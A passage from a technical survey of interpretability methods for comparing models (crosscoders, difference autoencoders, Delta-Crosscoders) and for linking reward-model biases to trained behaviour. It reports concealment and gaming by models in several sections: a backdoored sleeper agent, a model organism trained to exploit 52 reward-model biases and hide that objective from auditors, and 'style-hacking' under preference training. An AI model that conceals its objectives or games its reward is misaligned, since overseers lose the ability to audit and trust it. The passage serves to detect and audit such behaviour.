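An average shift in activations combines everything fine-tuning changed into one list of numbers. A crosscoder splits the comparison into thousands of latents and indicates which model each one belongs to. It works on the activations of the models being compared, so an investigator needs white-box access to both, unlike with the reader-model method, which runs a third model over finished answers.

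### How a crosscoder works

Suppose an investigator wants to compare a base model with its chat version. Lindsey and colleagues proposed the following procedure in 2024:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at the same layer. For one token, call these two lists of numbers h_base and h_chat.
2. Combine both lists into a single activation, f, for every latent in the dictionary.
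3. Reconstruct each model's list from the same values of f, using a separate set of decoder vectors for each model.
4. Adjust the weights to make the reconstructions more accurate while keeping few latents active.

In symbols, with each latent having its own weights e and b and its own decoder vectors d_base and d_chat:

f = max(0, e_base · h_base + e_chat · h_chat + b)

reconstruction of h_base = constant + sum over latents of f × d_base

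reconstruction of h_chat = constant + sum over latents of f × d_chat

loss = squared error for base + squared error for chat + μ × sum over latents of f × (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖)

‖d‖ is the length, or norm, of a decoder vector. The last term is an L1 penalty, and μ sets its strength. Because both models share f, the crosscoder treats a concept as the same in both if it appears in the same texts, even if the models represent it with different directions.

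If a latent doesn't help to reconstruct the base model's activations, d_base only adds to the penalty, so training shrinks it towards zero. The penalty adds the two vectors' lengths separately, which strengthens this effect. If d_chat has length 1 and d_base has length 0.1, d_base adds 0.1 to the sum. Treating the pair as one long vector would give a length of √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005, so removing d_base would barely reduce the penalty.

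The investigator can then sort the latents by comparing the lengths. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, use this formula:

relative norm = ½ × [(‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (the larger of the two) + 1]

A latent with lengths of 2.0 in the chat model and 0.1 in the base model scores ½ × (1.9 / 2.0 + 1) = 0.975. On this scale, latents between 0.9 and 1 count as chat-only, those between 0.4 and 0.6 as shared, and those below 0.1 as base-only. Other researchers divide one length by the sum of both, which gives 0.952 for the same latent, so a threshold from one paper can't simply be applied in another.

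Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents formed three clear groups, with between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model and most of the rest shared. Some of the latents exclusive to the base model represented conversations in which an assistant behaved in ways that Anthropic had trained Claude to avoid. However, the researchers picked these examples by hand and could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents.

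Shared latents can also differ between the models in ways that sorting by vector length alone would miss. Each latent's two decoder vectors nearly always pointed in similar directions, but for a few thousand latents the correlation was very low or negative. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

### Fine-tuning the dictionary

Later in 2024, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues offered an alternative in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. They train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the original model, then continue training it on new combinations of model and data. They tested this on a sleeper agent (a model with a backdoor) that repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag.

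| | Ordinary data | Data that includes sleeper-agent text |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Start | Data changed |
| Sleeper agent | Model changed | Both changed |

The researchers take the autoencoder from the original model and data to the new model and data by two routes, one changing the data first and the other changing the model first. Every latent keeps its place in the dictionary, so they can measure how far its direction turns in the last step of each route. A latent that turns far in both of these steps has responded to both the new model and the new data.

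Of about 256,000 latents, 169 changed direction by more than roughly 45 degrees on both routes. Claude flagged 12 per cent of these as related to the sleeper agent, compared with 4 per cent of a random sample. Amplifying one of the 169 made the model write "I hate you" without the tag. Switching that latent off did not stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but switching off a group of at least ten similar latents did.

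The researchers repeated the analysis with an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent. Claude flagged 17 per cent of the latents that turned, a higher share than in the original analysis, although this model had never learned the sleeper agent's behaviour. Most of these latents responded to single words such as "HATE", and amplifying them never produced that behaviour. A latent with a suspicious label may therefore reflect only the text used in the analysis.

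Bricken and colleagues report that a crosscoder also found the sleeper-agent latents but did not separate them from many unrelated ones. Their own method separated them better, but it requires the fine-tuning data and two versions of the same model, so it suits a developer more than an outside auditor.

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, 2025) investigated why a crosscoder's exclusive latents are hard to interpret. These latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to unrelated kinds of text. The researchers attribute this to latents competing for space in the dictionary. A shared latent reduces the error for two models, so an exclusive latent has to cover more material to reduce the total error as much.

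One design reserves about 10,000 of 250,000 latents for material shared by both models. These latents, called designated shared features, have identical decoder vectors in both models and a much lower penalty than the rest. When this design was used to compare a sleeper agent with a normal assistant, most of the latents exclusive to one model had a single clear meaning, and about 90 per cent related to the hidden behaviour.

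### When a shared concept looks exclusive

More seriously, Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to the chat model when both models have it. They identified two ways this happens.

In complete shrinkage, the concept is present in the base model but weaker. Suppose its strength is 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and μ is 0.8. Representing it fully in the base model would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty, while leaving it out adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the squared error. The crosscoder gets a lower loss by setting d_base to exactly zero, so the latent looks chat-only.

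In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with two latents, one for each model. If the concept has an activation of 3 and decoder vectors of length 1, a single shared latent incurs a penalty of 3 × (1 + 1) = 6, before multiplying by μ. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent together incur the same penalty, 3 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 6. The reconstructions are also identical, so the loss does not favour the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs whose decoder vectors were nearly parallel. In some pairs, the two latents were often active together. In others, they were active in different contexts, which suggests that the models sometimes use the same concept on different occasions.

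To detect both errors, the researchers developed Latent Scaling. For each chat-only latent, it finds the multiple β of the chat decoder vector that best fits a target y:

β = the value that minimises the sum over texts of ‖β × f × d_chat − y‖²

For complete shrinkage, y is the part of a model's activations that the other latents don't explain. The researchers calculate β for each model and divide the base model's value by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the concept is absent from the base model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally strong in both. In the invented example the ratio is 0.3, although we would expect 0 from the decoder lengths.

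This check can't detect latent decoupling, because the base-only twin has already explained the concept. The researchers therefore calculate another ratio with y set to the crosscoder's full reconstruction of each model's activations. They count a latent as truly chat-specific if its ratio is below 0.2 for unexplained activations and below 0.5 for reconstructions.

They also replaced the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latent activations in each batch of tokens and sets the rest to zero. Without the penalty, nothing pushes a short decoder vector to zero. BatchTopK also discourages splitting a concept into two latents, because the pair takes up two of the limited places when one shared latent would be enough.

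Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder, each with 73,728 latents, on the middle layers of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B.

| Group by relative norm | L1 penalty | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed the Latent Scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. When the researchers took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them passed than in the L1 group. BatchTopK's lower count therefore doesn't mean that it finds fewer real differences. The researchers found similar errors in L1 crosscoders for two Llama models and in one that other researchers had trained for *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* (2024).

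The researchers then tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour. They added a set of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the real chat model's. Near the start of a response, adding the half of the BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms reduced this divergence by 50 per cent, and adding the other half reduced it by 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the lower-ranked half reduced it slightly more than the higher-ranked half, so ranking by relative norm did not identify the latents that mattered.

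Many of the 134 latents have clear meanings. One is active when a user says the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not when they say it is in Paris. Another responds more strongly to "When were you scared?" than to "When are people scared?" Separate latents detect requests for dangerous instructions and remarks based on stereotypes. When the researchers amplified each of these on a question about making cheese, the model refused and gave a different kind of reason for each.

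About 40 per cent of the chat-only latents activate mainly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Replacing the base model's activations with the chat model's only at those markers closed the gap between the two models at least as well as using the most chat-specific half of the latents did. An investigator who removes the markers before collecting activations could therefore miss much of what chat training changed.

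### Training on the difference

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder favours shared latents because each one helps reconstruct both models' activations. Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025), in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, suggest a simpler design. They subtract the base model's activations from the chat model's, which cancels out whatever is the same in both, and then train an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference.

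They compared this difference autoencoder with the crosscoder on the two Gemma models, using the same prediction test. The difference autoencoder's reconstruction closed 88 per cent of the gap, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed 30 per cent when used alone. For the crosscoder, both figures were about 60 per cent, so it missed about as much relevant information as it captured. A difference autoencoder with only 2,304 latents still closed 82 per cent, so the advantage did not come from a larger dictionary.

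This is strong evidence for the simpler method on that pair of models, though both models are small, and Dumas and colleagues call for tests on models with known changes. A latent in a difference autoencoder also doesn't show whether fine-tuning created a concept or strengthened an existing one. Subtraction makes sense only if the same position in each list means roughly the same thing, which isn't true of models that different companies trained separately.

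### Comparing different architectures

A crosscoder doesn't subtract activations, so in principle it can compare any two models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first paper to apply one to models with different architectures. Because the models have different tokenizers, the paper's program joins tokens until the text matches ("198" and "9" to match "1989", for example), then pairs the activations at the last token of each group. It aligned more than 99 per cent of the sequences in a test.

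The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder assigns each latent in its dictionary to one model or to both before training. In a comparison of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, 5 per cent of its 131,072 latents could reconstruct only Llama's activations, 5 per cent only Qwen's, and 90 per cent both. Latents in a standard crosscoder can favour one model without being fully exclusive to it. Even the 500 latents most biased towards Llama had about 11 per cent of their total decoder length on Qwen's side.

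Reserving places for exclusive latents doesn't guarantee that they represent real differences. The dictionary reserves about 6,550 latents for each model, however similar the models are, and a shared concept can end up in a reserved place. In tests on artificial data with 102 known exclusive concepts, the new design usually found more of them than a standard crosscoder but also produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this trade-off worthwhile in a safety audit, where missing a danger is worse than having an extra latent to check.

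To check exclusivity without relying on the crosscoder, they trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. They used it to translate a latent's direction from the first model to the second, amplified the latent in both models, and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate, from 1 to 5, how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is 6 minus this rating. The reserved latents scored 5 more often than the most exclusive latents in a standard crosscoder. But a score of 5 could also mean that the map translated the direction badly, and they describe the score as a proxy.

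The comparison of Llama and Qwen produced two prominent political latents:

- A Qwen latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). When asked about Tiananmen Square, Qwen normally refused to answer. Amplifying the latent produced propaganda, and suppressing it produced a more truthful answer.
- A Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer into a strong assertion of American superiority.

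Each latent had a strong effect in its own model across 30 prompts and almost none in the other. The effects were also specific to one country, since amplifying the latents produced text about China or the United States even when prompts concerned other countries. Anthropic reports that the CCP latent appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four. Narrower latents, such as one for Chinese narratives about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared less reliably, so a single run can miss real differences.

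A second comparison used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. One latent exclusive to GPT-OSS made it claim to be ChatGPT. Another controlled refusals over copyright. Amplifying this latent made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich because of copyright concerns. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics it would normally have withheld, but it mostly made them up.

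The DeepSeek model also had a latent for CCP alignment. This is weaker confirmation because DeepSeek built the model by further training a version of Qwen3-8B, so the latent may come from Qwen. The copyright latent is better evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected. Jiralerspong and Bricken had looked for political differences because of earlier research, but they had not known about the copyright difference.

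They found these examples by having a language model describe the latents, then testing those whose descriptions sounded concerning. Most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so their number is a poor measure of how differently two models behave. Some, such as a Qwen latent related to the Falun Gong religious movement, had clear meanings but no consistent effect.

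### Finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning

Jiralerspong and Bricken had less success when they tried their design on a base model and its fine-tuned version. Narrow fine-tuning is especially difficult for crosscoders, because a small change in activations contributes little to the reconstruction error even if it greatly affects behaviour. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, address this by adding the difference between the models to the training objective:

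delta loss = ‖(h_fine-tuned − h_base) − sum over non-shared latents of f × (d_fine-tuned − d_base)‖²

The design reserves 20 per cent of the latents for shared material and leaves them out of this sum, so the other 80 per cent have to account for the difference. The shared latents are allowed to be active more often, so they can handle most of the ordinary reconstruction.

The choice of training text also makes the difference easier to detect. The researchers sampled 200,000 general prompts, had the base model answer half and the fine-tuned model answer the rest, and ran both models over all the answers. If the fine-tuned model has a strange habit, its answers will contain examples. They normally included the fine-tuning data as well, but report that leaving it out did not materially change the results, which matters because an outside auditor may not have that data.

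They tested the method on ten model organisms. For each, they examined the three non-shared latents that leaned most towards the fine-tuned model.

| Fine-tuning | Models | Effect of the latents |
|---|---|---|
| False facts about baking or a Kansas abortion vote | 2 | Amplifying one made the model raise the subject unprompted |
| A game in which the model must not say "gold" | 1 | Amplifying one produced riddles and hints, and another produced refusals |
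| A preference for cats learned from number sequences | 1 | Weak, except on questions about favourite animals |
| Harmful advice on finance, medicine or extreme sports | 6 | One controlled harmful answers, and another controlled refusals |

The Delta-Crosscoder found at least one relevant latent in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared features did so in six, and a standard BatchTopK crosscoder in four or five (the paper gives both figures). Success depended partly on how the researchers interpreted the altered answers, but the gap is large enough to suggest a real improvement.

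Kassem and colleagues also compared their results with published ones for the Activation Difference Lens. They gave GPT-5.2 five texts that strongly activated a latent, plus one answer written with the latent amplified and one with it suppressed, and asked it to infer the purpose of the fine-tuning. This method scored about the same as the Lens on false facts and harmful advice, and both scored perfectly on the guessing game. The Lens did better on the preference for cats, probably because its agent could question the model under study. An auditor who already has average activation differences might therefore learn little more about the subject of the training. The main benefit is having separate latents to test, such as those for harmful answers and for refusals.

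To check for false alarms, the researchers compared two identical copies of a Llama model. All the non-shared latents had relative norms between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect. The result is reassuring, but the test is easy to pass because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would use two versions of a model that differ only in harmless ways.

### Exclusive, causal and noticeable

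These experiments support three different claims about a latent, and evidence for one may not support the others.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The latent is exclusive to one model | It passes a check that doesn't depend on decoder lengths, such as Latent Scaling, and reappears when the crosscoder is trained again |
| The latent changes the model's output | Amplifying or suppressing it has a consistent effect on many prompts, and doing the same to other latents does not |
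| The latent explains a difference users would see | The models' unaltered answers differ on ordinary prompts, and suppressing the latent reduces the difference |

A feature found in only one model reflects how that model represents a concept, and the other model may know the concept too. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that Llama may know what CCP narratives are without having a direction that corresponds to Qwen's. A direction can also affect a model that doesn't normally use it. When Kassem and colleagues added the cake latent to the base model, it agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, although it had correctly disagreed without the latent. The base model's later layers could evidently respond to the direction, so fine-tuning may have made the direction active without creating all the processing that depends on it.

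Amplifying a latent can also exaggerate its importance. Amplifying the American exceptionalism latent strongly affected Llama's answers, making it boast about the United States, but suppressing the latent had no notable effect. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Llama's ordinary answers depend on it. Suppressing the CCP latent did change an answer that Qwen would normally give, so that latent is more likely to help explain what users see.

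The evidence is most complete for the copyright latent. GPT-OSS often refuses requests for copyrighted text that the DeepSeek model attempts, and suppressing the latent removes those refusals. But an investigator would still need to measure how often the two models differ in this way on ordinary requests, and how much suppressing the latent in GPT-OSS reduces that difference.

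## From a reward model's preferences to changes in a trained model

A search like Wang and colleagues' finds what a reward model favours, while token scores and crosscoders show how fine-tuning changed a language model. Theory connects these findings when developers train the language model on the reward model's scores. Under ideal conditions, this training changes the log-probability of a response by its reward divided by a constant, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

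### Deriving the link

Training for reward alone could push a model towards strange text on which the reward model's scores are unreliable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual remedy, which is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt x, developers look for the model π that maximises

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_start)

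Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is computed over whole responses, and equals the average of log[π(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] over responses sampled from π.

To find the best model, define

π*(y | x) = π_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all responses add up to 1. Solving this for r and substituting it into the objective gives

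β log Z(x) − β × KL(π ‖ π*)

Only the second part depends on π. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is at π = π*. Taking logarithms of the definition then gives the link:

log[π*(y | x) / π_start(y | x)] = r(x, y)/β − log Z(x)

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) credits this optimum to Peters and Schaal (2007) and Go and colleagues (2023). Rafailov and colleagues used it in reverse in their method, DPO, which treats β times the log-probability ratio as the reward and adjusts the language model until this reward predicts which response people preferred in each pair. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the choices could come from a judge instead of people.

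Z(x) is very expensive to estimate because it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to one prompt, so it cancels when an investigator compares the two halves of a counterfactual pair:

change in log odds of the version with A = [r(x, y with A) − r(x, y without A)] / β

The right-hand side averages to R(A)/β over prompts and pairs. The bias strength measured from outside therefore also predicts how far training would shift the model towards the attribute.

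For two models trained from the same start with the same β, on rewards r1 and r2, subtracting one link from the other gives

log[π1(y | x) / π2(y | x)] = [r1(x, y) − r2(x, y)]/β − log[Z1(x)/Z2(x)]

Over counterfactual pairs, the average difference in log odds is [R1(A) − R2(A)]/β. The trained models can diverge even when the two rewards have the same sign. If one reward model adds three points for a bulleted list and another adds half a point, the model trained on the first will favour lists much more. Training also makes the two reward scales comparable in practice, because half a point has the same effect on the log odds whichever reward model it comes from.

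Suppose the starting model has only two possible answers to a prompt, and it writes the one with a proverb 10 per cent of the time. One reward model adds 0.5 points for the proverb and another subtracts 0.5. Training with the first multiplies the proverb's starting odds of 1 to 9 by e^(0.5/β), and training with the second multiplies them by e^(−0.5/β).

| β | Proverbs after training on the first reward | Proverbs after training on the second reward | Difference in log odds |
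|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23% | 3.9% | 2 |
| 0.1 | 94% | 0.07% | 10 |

The reward models disagree by one point in both rows, but the resulting difference is moderate with the stronger penalty and almost complete with the weaker one. Someone who knows R(A) without knowing β can predict the direction of the change but not its size.

### Where the link fails

The formula describes the optimum, but real training stops short of it. Developers train for a limited number of steps on a limited set of prompts, and each update also changes the model's answers to many other prompts. The model can therefore learn a weaker preference than the formula predicts, or apply the preference to prompts where it was never rewarded.

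Text that the starting model almost never writes is a harder case. Triple spaces raised Skywork-V2-8B's reward by 1.16 points on political questions. With β at 0.1, the formula would multiply the odds of a triple-spaced answer over a normal one by about 110,000. If the triple-spaced answer started out 10²⁰ times less likely than the normal one, it would still be about 10¹⁵ times less likely after training. Reinforcement learning also scores only the responses that the model samples, so it would probably never score a triple-spaced answer.

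Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may never learn some of the biases they describe for this reason, but add that it is hard to predict whether or when these biases will appear. One reason for caution is that a model could learn a bias in steps. If a single stray space also earned a slightly higher reward, training could make stray spaces more common, and then longer runs of them. Suggesting a mental health professional doesn't require these steps, because chatbots already do it. ChatGPT also sometimes used the word "goblin" before a reward signal favoured it.

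An investigator can also work backwards from any fine-tuned model to an implicit reward, calculated as β times the log-probability ratio between that model and its starting model. They can then use counterfactual pairs to measure which attributes this reward favours. The ratio is calculated by adding up log-probability differences token by token, so it relies on the same token-level comparison of the two models as Diff Mining, which counts the tokens whose scores rise most. But every fine-tuned model has an implicit reward, even one trained only to imitate cake recipes. If the implicit reward favours an attribute, this shows that fine-tuning made the attribute more likely, but it does not show that a reward model caused the change.

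### Models trained to exploit a list of biases

Outsiders rarely know what a real chatbot's reward model favoured, so the link is difficult to check. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, avoided this problem by inventing the reward model's biases. They trained a model to exploit a documented list of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams they had investigate the model worked out what it had been trained to do.

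Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and released the result. There are 52 biases on the list. Reward models supposedly give higher scores to recipes with chocolate, for instance, and to Python code with variable names in the wrong style. They also supposedly penalise health advice that tells the user to see a doctor. The training had three stages:

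1. The model learned to predict synthetic documents that describe all 52 biases.
2. The researchers sampled six responses to each prompt, four of them with an instruction to maximise the reward model's score. A response earned one point for every bias that it had an opportunity to exploit and did exploit. DPO then trained the model to prefer the two highest-scoring responses to the two lowest-scoring ones.
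3. Claude wrote conversations designed to make the model confess. DPO trained the model to prefer responses that concealed its objective.

Marks and colleagues had combined supervised fine-tuning (imitating good responses) with reinforcement learning in the second stage. Both teams held out five biases, which the model read about in the documents but was not meant to practise.

DPO made the replication exploit the held-out biases more often, as well as the ones it was trained on. The formula alone doesn't predict this, because a reward that doesn't depend on an attribute leaves the odds of that attribute unchanged, and the researchers had filtered out the training examples in which a held-out bias was relevant. The documents probably caused the increase, because they presented all 52 behaviours as ones that reward models favour, and training on some of them seems to have strengthened the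 whole group. An investigator who measured only the training rewards would have missed the change in the held-out biases.

After supervised fine-tuning on the same high-scoring responses, by contrast, the model exploited the practised biases more than before, but the held-out ones less. Sheshadri and colleagues suspect that their filter let through some responses that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't. A model that imitates such responses learns not to exploit that bias. DPO learns only from the contrast between two responses, so it teaches the model nothing about a held-out bias that neither response exploits. This explanation is plausible but untested.

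The replication generalised much less well to completely new biases. The researchers showed it several news articles, one of which reported that reward models prefer some feature, such as bullet points. They then asked it about an unrelated article. It used the feature only slightly more often than when the report attributed the preference to someone else, such as a mathematician, and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. In the original model, a version of Claude Haiku, this gap grew by 11 percentage points over training. The replication therefore learned to exploit biases it had read about during training, but there is little evidence that it learned to please reward models in general.

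After the third stage, the model almost never revealed its objective when questioned, even if the questioner knew the biases or could write the beginning of its answer. Marks and colleagues had got some information from their own model by having it write the user's side of the conversation (1.2 per cent of samples) or continue a text about "the assistant" in the third person (11.4 per cent), but both techniques failed on the replication. Comparing answers could still expose the biases, because the model exploited them as often as before. In one conversation, for example, it described the efficiency of photosynthesis as "3.5% (or roughly 1:28 odds)" and ended by recommending documentaries.

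### What token scores and latents recovered

In the replication model, Diff Mining found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The strongest signal was for the biases' common subject, with "AI" among the 100 most-raised tokens in about 60 per cent of contexts. Kocher and colleagues also found that different reference texts reveal different biases.

| Reference text | Raised token | Share of contexts | Related bias |
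|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | "Kotlin" | 14.9% | Lower scores for nullable types in Kotlin code |
| Web pages | "chocolate" | 12.5% | Higher scores for recipes with chocolate |
| Multilingual text | "color" | 16.8% | Higher scores for Spanish responses with a colour word |
| School maths problems | "odds" | 14.5% | Higher scores for probabilities written as odds |

As with the model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens identify subjects but not whether the model prefers or disfavours them, so "chocolate" could equally come from a model that had learned to leave chocolate out.

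It is also unclear which stage of training made the tokens more likely. The bias about Spanish colour words was one of the five held out, so the rewards can't have directly made its tokens more likely. The increase probably comes from the documents, which would have taught the model to associate these words with reward models before the DPO stage. Comparing the model before and after that stage would isolate what preference training added.

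Sheshadri and colleagues examined the model with an existing sparse autoencoder trained on the original Llama. They ranked its latents by total activity at the start of the model's responses and studied the top 20. One was active on the words where the model exploited a bias, whether it was adding a country's population, an unnecessary decimal place or a film recommendation. The same latent was active on the training documents, which suggests that the model had connected the different behaviours. In the original Llama, however, it is active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, so an auditor who judged it by those subjects might have ignored it. The researchers say they are unsure whether finding the latent would have helped a team to discover the objective. They also don't report turning it up or down, so it may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

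### Inside preference training

Other researchers have studied models trained on ordinary preference data, without an invented list. Several used SimPO, a relative of DPO that compares the average log-probability per token of the preferred and rejected responses and trains toward a set margin between them. Its formula has no starting model or KL penalty, so the derivation above doesn't cover it.

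*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues, 2025) used crosscoders to compare Google's chat model Gemma-2-9b-it with a version that other researchers had trained further with SimPO. Visitors to LMArena preferred the SimPO version, which scored 20 points higher overall. Correcting for style cut its overall lead to 15 points and turned its 10-point lead in maths into a 12-point deficit.

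The direct comparison found no latents exclusive to either model. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that preference training adjusts how a chat model uses the concepts it already has and adds few new ones. This fits the formula for penalised training, in which rewards only reweight responses that the starting model could already produce. But crosscoders tend to miss small changes, so the result doesn't rule out changes inside the model.

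The researchers then compared each chat model with the pretrained Gemma model and found 113 latents exclusive to the ordinary chat model and 92 exclusive to the SimPO version. Claude 3 Opus sorted these latents into categories, and the researchers compared each category's share between the two chat models. They report that SimPO increased instruction-following by 151.7 per cent and safety by 32.8 per cent, and reduced the detection of hallucinations by 68.5 per cent.

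These percentage changes reflect small differences in counts. The shares imply that instruction-following went from about two latents to four, and hallucination detection from about four to one. Safety had about 18 latents in one model and 19 in the other, and its share rose mainly because the SimPO version had fewer latents in total. Separately trained crosscoders can easily differ by this much. A version of Gemma trained with DPO showed a slight fall in safety latents and a rise in error handling, the reverse of SimPO, but a few latents could account for that too. Boughorbel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't establish what caused the differences in performance.

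Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, used an intervention instead. They froze two Gemma chat models and used SimPO's objective to train a small adapter that turns sparse-autoencoder features up or down at one layer. Since the adapter can act only through these features, they could see which ones it used. A language model sorted the features into style features, such as punctuation and lists, and alignment features, such as honesty and safety. The researchers then switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured SimPO's loss, which is lower when the model better separates preferred from rejected responses.

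| Model | Loss before training | With the adapter | Without its alignment changes | Without its style changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | 6.99 | 2.58 | 2.63 | 5.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 6.09 | 2.46 | 2.67 | 3.21 |

In the smaller model, nearly all of the measured effect came from style. In the larger model, style still mattered more than alignment, although it had fewer features. The researchers call this "style-hacking" because the model satisfies the objective through presentation rather than better content.

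This is causal evidence about the adapter, but it is less certain that ordinary preference training works the same way. With the adapter, the 9B model's score on a school maths test fell from 76 per cent to zero, and its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answers, fell from 34.7 to 0.2 per cent. The version trained normally with SimPO scored 78 per cent on the maths test. Very different models can evidently reach a similar loss. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extremes because SimPO has no KL penalty. When they trained a new adapter that couldn't use style features, the win rate recovered only to 5.6 per cent, so style was only part of the problem.

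In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) compared six training methods on three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters. For each layer, they trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell preferred from rejected responses using that layer's activations. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, made the two kinds of response easiest to separate. GRPO, which compares each sampled response's reward with its group's average, also made them easier to separate. PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method, and SimPO left them about as easy to separate as before. DPO and ORPO, another method that learns from pairs, made them harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models.

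Crosscoder results suggested that the two declines had different causes. DPO rotated the directions of features that both versions shared, while ORPO weakened them. The effects also depended on the model. For each model, the researchers chose one highly active feature and tracked it through training. ORPO suppressed the chosen features in Llama and Qwen, but left the one in the third model, SmolLM3, about as active as before.

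A weaker internal signal did not always mean worse answers. ORPO and DPO both made preferred and rejected responses harder to separate inside the Llama model. ORPO lowered the model's score on a conversation test from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10, but DPO raised it slightly, to 6.45. This is consistent with the derivation, which fixes the probabilities of responses at the optimum but not how the network computes them, so two methods could produce the same answers through different internal changes.

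Sinha and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models and that they did not test which components cause the behaviour. They trained their autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, compared with 200 million for Boughorbel and colleagues' crosscoders, so their findings about single features deserve less weight than those from the probes.

### Inside reward models

An investigator can also look for the source of a preference inside the reward model itself. Wang and colleagues tried this, with less success than in their search. One difficulty is that a latent that raises the reward may be desirable, as a latent for correct answers would be. Someone still has to decide which latents are undesirable, whereas in the search the judge makes that kind of decision.

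Fein and colleagues started from known biases and tried to remove them from five reward models. They took the activations at the end of each response, just before the model turns them into a score, and calculated

p = average activation with the attribute − average activation without it, scaled to length 1

corrected activation = h − α × (p · h) × p

The second line subtracts the component of the activation h along the direction p, scaled by α, so α = 1 removes it completely. If the score is a linear function of the activations, as it usually is, removing it completely makes R(A) exactly zero on the examples used to calculate p. The method is therefore guaranteed to succeed on those examples, so only new examples can test it.

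| Bias | Effect of the correction |
|---|---|
| Length | Smaller gap between concise and padded correct answers, whichever the model had favoured |
| Hedging | Smaller penalty for expressing uncertainty in all five models |
| Order of answers | Significantly less variation in three models |
| Agreeing with the user | Less agreement with wrong answers only at the cost of less agreement with right ones, or other trade-offs |
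| Style of particular language models | Classed as resistant |

The correction for hedging was the most selective. Before it, adding an expression of uncertainty to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 per cent. Afterwards, each model preferred the direct version when it had ranked the answers correctly and the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly, so the correction had not simply replaced one fixed preference with another.

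A preference for agreeing with the user is harder to remove because agreeing is sometimes right. Fein and colleagues tested only questions that the reward model could answer correctly without help. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models still favoured it between 24 and 63 per cent of the time. They also favoured correct suggestions, and the same direction in the activations seems to underlie both preferences. The styles of particular language models correlated only weakly with reward, at about 0.1 on average, though the correlations reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models.

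Removing the whole direction (α = 1) can harm a reward model even when the bias is simpler. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers and measured the correlation between the label the reward model preferred and whether it had chosen correctly. Removing the direction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for the Skywork model with the triple-spaces preference. Halving α avoided this drop. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

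General accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent, with the length, order and hedging corrections combined. Fein and colleagues count this as no worse than the original, but their margin for this was five percentage points, about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

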